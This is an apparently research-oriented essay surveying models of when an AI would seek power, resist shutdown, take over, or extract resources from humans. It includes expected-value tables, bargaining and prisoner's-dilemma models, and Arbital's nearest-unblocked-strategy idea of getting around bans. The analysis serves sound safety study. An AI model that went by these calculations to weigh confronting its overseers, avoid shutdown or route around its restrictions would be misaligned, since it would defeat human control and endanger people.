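Carlsmith notes that an AI might seek only a little more freedom, a few more resources or slightly better odds of survival, as people often do. The AI would weigh each gain against what it would have to do to get it, and might decide that ten extra processors are worth it but a data centre is not.

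In the three-stage example, suppose the AI could complete the first stage and then stop. Its work is worth 60 to it without the extra access and would be worth 68 with it. It has a 90% chance of getting the access and would get 0 if it failed, so trying is worth 61.2, slightly more than 60, and the AI tries. Once it has the access, attempting the other two stages is worth 56, which is less than 68. It therefore stops there, having gone rogue without ever aiming at control of the system.

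If the AI's operators later give it control of the resources for some unrelated reason, holding on to them is worth 70. Unless the grant also makes its ordinary work more valuable, stopping is still worth only 68, so the AI now has a reason to take a step it had earlier rejected. Carlsmith expects takeover scenarios to involve AIs aiming directly at takeover at some point, but they need not begin that way.

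An AI can stop halfway only if it can keep what it has gained. Carlsmith observes that human rebellions are often closer to all-or-nothing. A general who has seized half the capital usually can't return to barracks and keep that half. An AI that has quietly obtained some extra computing time may be able to stop, while one that has openly resisted shutdown may have no good option except to continue. For an AI in that second position, the power it has gained so far is valuable mostly for what it makes possible.

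Small gains can attract AIs that would never attempt anything larger. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a very risk-averse AI that prefers a nearly certain theft of $10 to a larger but less certain payment. Carlsmith imagines an AI that steals a modest amount of resources, uses them for some goal over the medium term, and never attempts a full takeover. People who catch such behaviour can learn from it and correct it, which they may not be able to do after an attempt at total control.

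### Keeping what was taken

An employee who steals from her company has to avoid the police, but she can rely on other people to grow her food and run the banks. An AI that took over the world might not be able to rely on others in this way.

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, describes what a population of AIs would need to keep going if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply, their chips and the buildings that house them, probably with large numbers of robots. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and manufacture new chips. They might have to prepare for geomagnetic storms and for pollution from their own industry. Cotra wrote that AIs clearly couldn't do all this yet, but thought a self-sufficient population was more likely than not within ten years.

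AIs that killed everyone before they reached this point would also destroy themselves, so an AI that wants to survive can't take that kind of path yet. But Cotra thinks AIs might keep firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. They would then have to pay or coerce those people to keep working. Some AIs have an inhibition against coercion, and they would have to repeat it for as long as they needed the labour.

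In a full takeover, Carlsmith generally treats the AI as having gained power once humanity has been permanently disempowered. Preventing people from regaining control before then is part of the path, while having to repair power stations afterwards makes the power less valuable.

More power can also bring new disadvantages. Gallow points out that an agent with more options may have to deliberate longer, and that having more options than others can provoke resentment and competition. An AI that doubled its resources might have to use some of the gain to defend them.

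### Confrontation when success is uncertain or temporary

Saklakov's model of confrontation leaves out most of these difficulties, because in it an agent that confronts humans always wins and nobody can shut it down afterwards. Under these assumptions, the patient agent from the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, would confront humans even if doing so lost it up to about 48.75 steps of reward.

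The table varies these assumptions. The first row is from Saklakov. The others extend the model and assume that a failed confrontation leaves the agent with no further reward, and that the agent incurs the cost whether or not it succeeds.

| Assumption about confrontation | Highest cost the agent would accept |
|---|---|
| Certain success, no upkeep and no later risk | about 48.75 |
| 75% chance of success | about 24 |
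| Certain success, but upkeep takes a quarter of the reward at every step | about 24 |
| Certain success, but a 0.5% chance at each later step of losing everything | about 16 |
| All three difficulties together | none: it cooperates even if confrontation is free |

If success is uncertain but permanent and there is no upkeep, a confrontation cost of 20 raises the chance of success the agent needs from about 51% to about 71%.

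The 0.5% risk makes the largest difference of the three, although it is only half the 1% risk the agent faced before. If the risk stayed at 1% after confrontation, the agent would do slightly better by cooperating, because confrontation would lose it a step's reward without making it any safer. The agent can gain only protection from shutdown in this model, and a takeover that left it exposed to a counterattack, a rival AI or a failing power grid would give it much less protection.

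A less patient agent would also give up far less reward. Saklakov calculates that with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown at each step, the agent would give up only about 3.74 steps of reward, even if success were guaranteed. Its risk of shutdown is ten times higher, but it values the future rewards it would be protecting much less.

For what he calls a misaligned agent, Saklakov counts only the practical costs of confrontation, such as resources lost in the conflict. For an aligned agent, he sets the cost so high that confrontation is never worthwhile. Many real AIs could fall between the two. If an agent with no upkeep and no later risk had an inhibition against confrontation worth 30 steps of reward, the highest practical cost it would accept would fall from about 48.75 steps to 18.75. The inhibition would protect people while the practical cost was high, but might not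 be enough if that cost fell.

Saklakov also mentions representing an aligned agent by making its reward very negative whenever it operates without human oversight. He treats this as equivalent to a huge cost of confrontation, and in his model both do prevent the agent from confronting anyone. But the huge cost only makes the agent averse to taking control from humans, not to operating without oversight afterward. If lightning destroyed the off-switch, an agent averse only to disabling it would carry on working, with no one able to stop it. An agent averse to operating without oversight would want someone to repair the switch.

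## What the AI can get without seizing power

An AI that could double its computing power by force has no reason to use force if its developer would give it the same computers for doing its job. If an AI values seizing power at 100 and failing at 0, and has no objection to the methods required, the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt depends on its best alternative. It needs at least a 20% chance if that alternative is worth 20, but at least a 90% chance if it is worth 90.

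Without seizing power, an AI could simply do its assigned work, which is worth a lot to it if the work serves its goals. It might also trade, for example by designing a vaccine in return for computing time. It might gain influence lawfully, by giving advice that people come to rely on or by running a profitable company. Or it might accept a deal in which people reward it for cooperating, which suits an AI whose goals take few resources to satisfy.

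### Getting rich instead of fighting

Barnett's case against violent takeover, in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, depends on how much an AI could get peacefully. He suggests that an AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and spend the money on an enormous number of paperclips. An AI considering war would have to compare victory with that wealth rather than with having nothing. The waste and risk of war would then be reasons against takeover even for an AI that doesn't care about people.

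Barnett expects AIs to have different goals from one another. He thinks any war for control of the world would probably be between two coalitions that each include both humans and AIs. He doesn't assume that AIs will be weaker than humans or worse at coordinating.

Barnett doubts that powerful agents with different values will always have an instrumental reason to take what others own, because the same reasoning would apply to people. Almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. This is good evidence that a difference in values isn't enough to cause a war. But most people also depend on one another's work and face police and courts if they turn to violence, and a powerful AI might not be constrained in either way.

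As AIs grow more powerful, they should lose less and risk less by going to war. Barnett replies that the benefits of takeover may also shrink relative to compromise. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, is certain to win a war, and already lawfully owns 95% of the world's resources. Conquest can add at most five percentage points. A war that destroyed 6% of the world's resources would leave the AI with 94% of the original total, slightly less than it had before, while a war that destroyed only 1% would leave it with 99%.

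The argument is much weaker for an AI that becomes strong before it becomes rich. If it owned only 5% of everything, even the more destructive war would leave it with 94%.

### Three replies

One commenter expected AIs to place a value "very close to zero" on the alternatives to takeover. He thought their values would hardly overlap with ours, and that people wouldn't manage to commit to sharing future wealth with a cooperative AI. The lack of shared values alone doesn't support this conclusion, because an AI that wants only paperclips can still value wages it can spend on paperclips. The commitment problem is more serious, because wages that an AI's owner can confiscate at any time may be worth almost nothing to the AI.

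The same commenter's worry about plans that only look harmless also applies to lawful work. If an AI takes a job to get access to systems it could use in a later attempt to seize power, paying it more would make cooperation more attractive but might also fund that attempt.

Another commenter argued that a takeover could be lawful and peaceful without being voluntary. In his most extreme example, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. Barnett said he would call this violent and unlawful. The commenter answered that the AIs could use legal lobbying instead of bribes, and that nobody calls coal companies violent for slowly melting the ice caps. He also imagined AIs inventing an ideology so persuasive that people willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy. Barnett thought it would be hard to separate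 propaganda from honest persuasion in such speculative cases. He conceded that his argument doesn't address a peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control.

### The same power by a permitted path

Suppose one AI takes control of a country's electricity grid by hacking, while another buys the grid one company at a time from owners who are glad to sell. Both end up controlling the grid, but the second AI doesn't have to break any rules and risks little if a purchase falls through. If its developer built it to invest in energy companies, it may not have gone rogue.

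People would depend on an AI for electricity whether it had bought the grid or stolen it. If the AI later tried to divert the electricity to its own computers, they might be no better able to stop it after a sale than after a theft. An AI can therefore gain control harmlessly and still do harm with it. A strong inhibition against theft may just mean that the AI takes longer to reach the same position.

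The permitted path still has advantages for people. The sellers are paid, and a government can notice the purchases and block the next one. These advantages end if the AI's growing wealth also gives it control over the government.

### Thompson's zinc model

Barnett assumes a legal system that the AI can work within. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers what happens as legal protection disappears. His AI wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, so it must buy it or steal it.

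In the benchmark version, the AI moves first, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. Thompson specifies only the order of the payoffs, so the numbers below are illustrative.

| What happens | Value to the AI | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| The AI buys the zinc | 60 | 40 |
| It steals the zinc and nobody responds | 100 | −50 |
| It steals the zinc, and people take it back and punish the AI | −40 | −30 |

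If the AI steals, people lose 50 by doing nothing and 30 by responding, so they respond. The AI expects this and buys the zinc. But if people would lose 70 by responding, they would do nothing, and the AI would steal. A harsh penalty deters the AI only if people would be willing to impose it. Thompson adds that people may rationally tolerate some small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

**Rival AIs.** Now suppose the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If the AI steals from people, they can move some of their zinc production to a rival's area, where they would lose less. The game repeats indefinitely, and the AI can now also take only some of the zinc, leaving people enough that they stay.

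Let S be what the AI gets in the round when it steals everything, T what it gets each round by skimming, and L what it gets each round after people have left. With a discount factor of γ, skimming forever is worth T/(1 − γ), and stealing is worth S + γL/(1 − γ). Skimming is at least as good if

γ ≥ (S − T) / (S − L)

If S is 100, T is 70 and L is 20, the AI skims as long as γ is at least 0.375. It never pays for the zinc, because Thompson assumes that even the reduced income after people leave is worth more to it than trading.

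If the rivals collude or one AI dominates them all, people have no better alternative. Thompson argues that a patient AI would still do better to tax people than to rob them of everything, because people it had robbed would have less reason to produce zinc. The condition is the same as before, except that L is now what the AI can take from people who have mostly given up producing.

Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output. The AI could show this restraint without being kind to its subjects. They would get nothing in return for the tax, and Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education, but only to the extent that these increased what it could extract.

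Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. But how much an AI cares about later years depends on its goals, not on how long it could last. He also warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire. A short time horizon may stop a weak AI from starting a long campaign for power, but it would also remove a strong AI's reason to leave anything for later. This warning seems compatible with Carlsmith's precondition that an AI must look far enough ahead to gain power and use it, because Thompson's monopolist already has the power.

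**Trade on credit.** In the last version, the AI can deal with people only once, so it has no future tax income to protect and would steal any surplus they produced. People therefore produce only what they need for themselves, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance.

Suppose the AI values buying zinc at 60, leaving people alone to do something else at 30, and stealing their small supplies at 5. People haven't yet made the zinc it would buy, so the AI has to wait for it, and paying in advance is worth 60γ, where γ is the AI's discount factor. The AI pays if γ is at least 0.5 and otherwise leaves people alone. Thompson adapted this game from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The game ends once people deliver the zinc, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI then takes its payment back.

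Thompson concludes that people fare worst only if they can't credibly punish the AI, they can't move out of its reach, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Whether the AI would still need people

The last two versions protect people because the AI wants what they will produce in future. If it can instead seize the mines and run them with robots, only a credible punishment would still deter it. In the monopolist example, L is then what the robots produce. If that is 80 a round and taxing people would bring in 70, the formula requires γ to be at least 1.5, which is impossible because a discount factor can't exceed 1. Patience no longer protects people, because a more patient AI has even more to gain from seizing the mines. Moving to a rival's area wouldn't help either if the robots could replace everyone who left, and an AI with its own zinc has no reason to pay for more in advance.

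Thompson's defence is comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing nanomachines. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains the idea with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves.

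Software can copy itself, so an AI is less likely to run short of time than of chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein show that whether the AI gains from hiring people depends on which of the two is scarcer. Suppose a repair takes the AI's robots two kilowatt-hours of electricity and an hour of time on a chip. A human technician needs no chip, but uses ten kilowatt-hours in food, heating and transport. An AI that is short of chips gains an hour of chip time by hiring the technician. An AI that is short of energy saves eight kilowatt-hours by doing the repair itself. It would also have reason to seize the world's power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark".

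The restraint Thompson describes therefore depends on people not competing with the AI for whatever it needs most. This condition may hold while AIs still rely on human technicians and factory workers, but Cotra thought a self-sufficient population of AIs was more likely than not within ten years. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay it with if it needs nothing they have.

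### Why a war could happen anyway

Two sides may fail to agree on peace even when both would gain from it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard bargaining model from the study of international conflict, in which two sides compete for a pot of resources. War destroys part of the pot and gives the winner the rest.

If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the pot, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the pot, to each. Any agreement that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is at least as good as war for both sides. This example illustrates Barnett's argument about waste, but people might keep very little under such an agreement. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it would insist on at least 76% of the pot, and people would do at least as well by accepting 4% as by fighting.

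Goldstein thinks AIs and humans are especially likely to disagree about who would win. If each side in the example thought it had a 70% chance, each would demand at least 56% of the pot, and no division could satisfy both. They would have no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Both sides would also have reason to bluff. Many people might assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain.

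A shift in power can cause war even if both sides agree on each side's odds of winning. Suppose there are two periods, each with a pot of resources. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war now and will have a 90% chance in the second period. The winner of a war now takes both pots, less the 20% of each that the war destroys. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44 pots. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the second pot, leaving them at most 28%. Even if the AI gave them the whole first pot, they would have only 1.28 pots, so they do better to fight now.

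The AI could prevent this war by guaranteeing people a larger share later, but people would have to trust it to keep its word once it was stronger. If the AI expected an attack, it might strike first. Some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, any agreement between people and an AI about an off-switch would change who could enforce that agreement.

Goldstein also worries that a limited war would be hard to keep limited. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's civilians because each has civilians to protect. AIs might have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return.

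The model doesn't apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. Goldstein compares that situation to people stepping on anthills. For AIs roughly as powerful as humans, his proposals include measuring their capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs property and contract rights so that both sides have more to lose from war.

### Legal rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein develop the proposal about AI rights. Under current law an AI is its owner's property. The owner can delete it, retrain it or take anything it earns, and can call on the state for help if it resists. A company has good reason to replace an AI that only partly shares the company's goals, so such an AI can expect to gain little by cooperating.

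They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which people and the AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacking means trying to permanently disempower the other side. For people, that includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

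Each side, the AI and people, gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Only the ranking of these numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that some of their conclusions depend on that ranking.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down might not help either. It would benefit the AI only at people's expense, so an AI could reasonably doubt that people would keep respecting it.

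Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, since trade can benefit both sides. A contract between humans and AIs not to conquer each other would be worthless, because after a successful conquest there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each small trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

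This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but a steep enough discount changes the result. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A discount that low may be realistic if an AI makes thousands of trades a day, but not if it makes one a month.

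They also assume that an attack ends the game with the payoffs in the table, no matter how many trades came before it. A real AI might keep what it had earned from trade and use it to fight, so an AI that expected trade to make it stronger could cooperate for years and then attack.

Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, both sides may still attack. An AI that expects people to attack does better by attacking than by cooperating and losing everything. Contract rights give the AI a reason to choose peace if it trusts people to do the same. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help create that trust by giving both sides the same expectations.

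Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But this evidence may not apply to trade with AIs, because neither side in these cases could copy itself or replace the other's workers with machines.

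For contracts to be worthwhile, AIs would also need the right to own property and to sue anyone who damaged them or their property. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it, whereas threats can't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy. An AI that improved itself quickly or made millions of copies of itself could upset the balance of power. Privacy could let an AI develop dangerous abilities unseen, and would make it harder for people to judge its strength. Salib and Goldstein are undecided about political rights, and point out that foreign companies can own property and enforce contracts without a vote.

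These limits would slow an AI's growth in ability, but they wouldn't stop it from buying an electricity grid. A government could tax the AI heavily to keep it from becoming too rich. But a higher tax would leave the AI with less to gain by obeying the law, so a lower chance of success would be enough to make going rogue worthwhile.

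## When an AI is strong enough to ignore the path

Wages, courts and trading partners can restrain an AI that would lose something by fighting. An AI that was almost sure to win would have little need to consider defeat, and if it could win in many ways, it could avoid any method it disliked. It would only have to decide whether it preferred the result of winning to its best alternative.

Bostrom called this kind of strength a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk is about a superintelligent AI in roughly this position, and that the writing's conclusions depend heavily on the AI being that strong.

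### The classic argument

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith reconstructs the argument he finds in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in much of the work of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. It has five premises:

1. People will build AIs that plan, follow through, and care about results over a long enough period.
2. Some of these AIs will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different methods.
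3. Most goals such an AI could have will make it value a successful takeover at least slightly more than its best alternative, leaving aside what the takeover involves.
4. Because it has so many methods to choose from, the AI will find one that involves nothing it objects to.
5. Because success is so likely, it hardly matters how bad failure would be.

The AI therefore chooses to take over.

Premises 4 and 5 explicitly depend on takeover being easy. Supporters of the argument often need the same assumption to defend the premise about goals. They can answer the earlier example of the ruined kingdom by saying that a strong enough AI could take the kingdom intact. They can answer the example of the person who would have to leave their family by saying that a strong enough AI could somehow take over and stay at home too. Carlsmith points out that each answer assumes an even more powerful AI.

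The word "most" in the premise about goals is also a problem. If developers can select an AI's goals, it matters less what most possible goals would lead to. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but nobody concludes from this that a new car won't start. People who worry about alignment doubt that developers can select goals well enough. Carlsmith considers this an open empirical question.

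He suspects that many people who dismiss AI takeover don't believe AIs will become this powerful, and that they would worry much more if they did. One commenter, who accepts the argument, thought there would be little reason to worry if any of its premises were wrong. That goes too far, because an AI with a 70% chance of success would still attempt takeover if it needed only a 60% chance to find the attempt worthwhile. But without the premise that takeover is very easy, the argument no longer applies to AIs with nearly any goal, and someone has to work out the threshold for a particular AI.

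### Likely success and many routes

In the earlier formula, going rogue pays when p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > N. If success is certain, p is 1 and the term with F disappears. If the AI also has no objection to the path, I is 0, and all that remains is

A > N

An AI that valued the payout at 60.01 and its best alternative at 60 would then go rogue.

Success is never quite certain, but the more the AI prefers success to its best alternative, the more risk of failure it will accept. When I is 0, it will accept any chance of failure below (A − N)/(A − F). The table gives this limit for an AI whose best alternative is worth 60.

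| Value of the payout | Limit if failing is worth 0 | Limit if failing is worth −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1.6% | 0.09% |
| 70 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 40% | 3.6% |

The classic argument works even if an AI has only a little ambition, but such an AI will attempt a takeover only if the attempt is extremely unlikely to fail.

Carlsmith separates two properties that the phrase "very easy" tends to conflate. Power-seeking is *easy* if an attempt is highly likely to succeed, which makes the AI's aversion to failure irrelevant. It is *many-path* if the AI has many different ways to get the power, which makes its inhibitions less likely to stop it.

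Suppose an AI would certainly succeed in taking over if it lied to one particular engineer, but had no other way to do it. A strong enough dislike of lying would still prevent the takeover. Another AI might have a hundred plans, some involving nothing it disliked, but each with a 30% chance of success and no second try. The risk of failure might deter this AI, but its inhibitions wouldn't, because it could choose a plan that avoided them. Carlsmith expects a high chance of success and a wide choice of plans usually to go together, because an AI that is very likely to succeed can probably get past many obstacles, and so probably has several ways to take over.

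### Taking over the world for one paperclip

*Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, rather than stopping, it can always do slightly better by becoming more certain that there are ten. Carlsmith's single-paperclip AI would take over the world for the same reason.

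If takeover had no drawbacks, even a tiny gain in certainty would be reason enough to attempt it. But a 1% chance of losing the paperclip was enough to deter the AI in the earlier example, which was already 99.9% sure it had the paperclip. Takeover would be worth attempting only if the chance of losing the paperclip were smaller than the AI's remaining doubt, which is one in 1,000. An AI that had checked more carefully and was 99.9999% sure would need the risk to be below one in a million.

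Only the threat to the paperclip deters this AI, since it doesn't otherwise mind being shut down. If the people who stopped it would leave the paperclip on the desk, failure would be no worse for it than behaving well, and it would attempt a takeover however unlikely it was to succeed.

Carlsmith finds the example's silliness instructive because it shows how few downsides Bostrom imagined a takeover would have for the AI. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* proposed instead telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that an AI able to understand "make ten paperclips" should be able to understand the rest. This remedy adds an inhibition rather than making a takeover riskier for the AI, so it works only if the AI can't find a way around the inhibition.

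### The nearest unblocked neighbour

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, explains that when people forbid an AI's favourite plan, its next choice may be the most similar plan that the rule doesn't cover.

In the entry's example, an AI's goal is to make people happy. It behaves well until it becomes clever enough to think of giving them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts planning to invent a new one. When they penalise the AI for forcing any drug on anyone, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying people to do it, and then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

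An AI is likely to get around a ban by finding a close substitute if it searches for whatever best serves its goal, doesn't fully share or understand what people value, and has too many similar options for anyone to list. A rule against playing in the centre works in noughts and crosses because anyone can check that no other square does the same job. A ban on heroin is harder to make work because nobody can check every substance that has much the same effect.

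An AI with a rule against killing people could get around it in several ways. It might find a plan in which nobody dies. It might do something that people would call killing but that its own concept of killing doesn't include. Or, as Carlsmith notes, it might design a new AI without the rule and let that AI do the killing. The classic argument relies on such workarounds, so it doesn't need to assume that the AI wants power enough to break its own rules.

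A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that reasonable developers would build an AI to maximise something and then patch it with penalties, since that design looks doomed for many other reasons. The entry's author replied that other designs would probably also turn out to search for the best option among a great many. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers whether an AI shown enough patches could work out the other restrictions people would want, such as not imprisoning small children. The risk is that it might just learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. A reader added a real example of the problem from Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It played a naval wargame and several times found a strategy close to one that a rule change had blocked.

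Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing takeover than the heroin example might suggest. If developers had good control over an AI's inhibitions, they could give it broad ones against lying, manipulating people, hacking, taking over, and doing anything the developers wouldn't approve of at the time. He thinks this might leave few unblocked neighbours. If the AI had only a few routes to power, even rough training against bad behaviour might block them all. But an AI with too many inhibitions would be useless for ordinary work.

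How well a rule works also depends on what the routes have in common. Suppose an AI has 20 routes to power, and its rules have a 90% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one route is open is then about 88%. But if people could block any of these routes once they knew the AI was taking it, the AI would have to hide its plan, and a rule against deception could block all 20. The same rule would do much less to restrain an AI so strong that people couldn't stop it even if it announced its plan.

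### Near-absolute power

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about extreme cases without using Carlsmith's framework. He defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't do better than this, whatever its goal, because absolute power lets it choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, since small changes in the available probabilities make only small differences to expected utility.

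With near-absolute power, AIs with different goals would also stop disagreeing, in most cases, about which position is better. In the earlier contract example, the hard-to-please AI wanted one of the five companies to win and chose the promotion, while the easy-to-please AI wanted one of them to lose and chose the veto. Suppose either AI could raise any company's chance of winning to 95%, with the other four splitting the remaining 5% equally.

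| Type of AI | Best of the earlier options | Near-absolute power |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to please | about 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Easy to please | 1 | about 0.99 |

The hard-to-please AI would take a large risk to get this power. The easy-to-please AI could already veto the company it disliked, so it has no reason to seek more power. Tarsney allows for such cases. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most of these agents unless they can already expect something very good without it, or getting it would require a large sacrifice.

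Tarsney contrasts this with a complicated world of many powerful agents, much like today's human world. Even the most powerful people can't expect to get close to absolute power, and seeking power is usually risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. If AIs live in a world like that, he thinks, we may not be able to predict much about what they will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

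### Whether one AI will be that far ahead

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. The host compared this to a fight between a group with guns and a group with swords.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if the leading AIs improved extremely fast. But he doesn't think it is obvious, because slightly weaker AIs would already have spent time improving computer security and testing the systems meant to contain the superintelligent one, and some of them might be monitoring it. Competing companies' AIs would be improving quickly too. It is also unclear how much better one superintelligence would do than many fast, easily copied AIs that were only somewhat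 smarter than people.

In a very simple model of AI progress, each project's AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, so even a small lead eventually becomes enormous. Carlsmith doubts that this would hold given real-world complications. For example, an AI might be able to stay ahead only by training new AIs, and it would then have to secure their cooperation. But his best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could get through present-day defences "like butter", and that several ways to take over would then become plausible.

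An AI also doesn't need a decisive advantage to have reason to try to take power. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith notes that there may be no single moment when an AI gets such an advantage, and that each new AI may instead be somewhat more likely to succeed than the last. If four successive AIs had chances of 30%, 50%, 70% and 95%, and each had reason to try only when its chance was at least 60%, the third would have reason to try despite a 30% chance of failing.

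### Depending on AIs not to try

People could use other AIs to stop any one AI from becoming strong enough to take over. They might need one superintelligent AI to defend their computers from a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise an assistant whose work they couldn't understand. This protects them only if these AIs don't join the attack or start one of their own.

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations.

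| Situation | How people could avoid it | What would have to happen for people to lose control |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI | That AI tries |
| Several AIs could take over together | Rely less on AIs to restrain one another, and keep them from coordinating | All of them try, and they coordinate |
| Several AIs could disempower people by acting separately within a short time | Very difficult, because keeping them from coordinating isn't enough | All of them seek power at about the same time |
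| Several AIs could do so by acting separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next | All of them seek power before people can recover |

He thinks people may well avoid the first situation and should try to. The others are harder to avoid, though he sees some ways to depend less on AI agents, such as using AI systems that don't act as agents, security tools that people can check for themselves, and technology that favours defenders.

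All four are examples of what Carlsmith calls a *global vulnerability condition*, in which people keep control only because AIs choose not to seek power, or because efforts to limit what the AIs can do are working. He expects AI development to lead to one unless something interrupts it.

But the AIs might not try to take over even if no one trained them not to. Ordinary training might leave an AI with no interest in attempting a takeover that would require a great deal of lying, stealing and murder and have a 1% chance of success. Carlsmith compares the situation to a small science experiment near a supervolcano. The experiment must not set off an eruption, but there may never have been any danger that it would.

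### Dividing the payout

A takeover by several AIs is harder to explain than a takeover by one. Carlsmith says someone who predicts it has to explain why all the necessary AIs have goals that would lead them to take part, how they coordinate, why the deal is worth it for each of them, and why they didn't make a different deal, perhaps one that left people with a real share of power. As an analogy, he asks why a large group of people doesn't get together to steal everything one man, Bob, owns. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but the thieves would also have to organise themselves, each would get only a small share, and they would have no particular reason to choose Bob.

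Suppose a joint takeover has a 90% chance of success, failure is worth 0, and the AIs would divide everything equally. One of them values resources in proportion to their amount and could lawfully get 20% of everything. It would join a group of four, where its expected share is 22.5%, but not a group of five, where its expected share is only 18%. If a takeover needed ten such AIs, none of them would have reason to take part.

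If the ten AIs are instead copies of one model and all want the same thing for the world, they have nothing to divide, so joining is worth 90 to each. But copies don't necessarily share goals in this way. Carlsmith points out that each copy might want power for itself, as the clones of a selfish psychopath would.

Whether people are safer with many AIs also depends on how similar the AIs are. *The polarity problem* compares two worlds, one with a single superintelligence that has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one with many superintelligences, a tenth of which are aligned. It argues that people are more likely to survive in the second world, because some of the AIs would be on their side, and because people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do. This assumes that some of the AIs turn out well even if others don't. Carlsmith notes that AIs trained by similar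 methods may have similar faults, even at different companies. If training had a 10% chance of aligning all of the AIs and otherwise aligned none, people would have a 90% chance of having no AI on their side.

AIs acting separately don't have to agree on how to split what they seize, but they may have to fight one another for it. They would also all have to go rogue before people had dealt with the first ones. If three AIs each had an independent 10% chance of going rogue in a given month, the chance that all three did so that month would be 0.1%. A war or natural disaster could make it easier for all of them to seize power. If it raised each AI's chance of going rogue to 60%, the chance that all three did so would be about 22%.

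One AI's attempt to take power could also lead other AIs to join in, either to get a share of the power or because they expected people to tighten security everywhere after catching the first one. Carlsmith observes that this could produce something close to a coordinated rebellion even if the AIs had never communicated.

### The weaker AIs that come first

A defender of the classic argument can reply that these complications apply only to AIs of limited strength. Someone may eventually build AIs that can take over easily and in many ways, and those are the AIs that could do the most harm.

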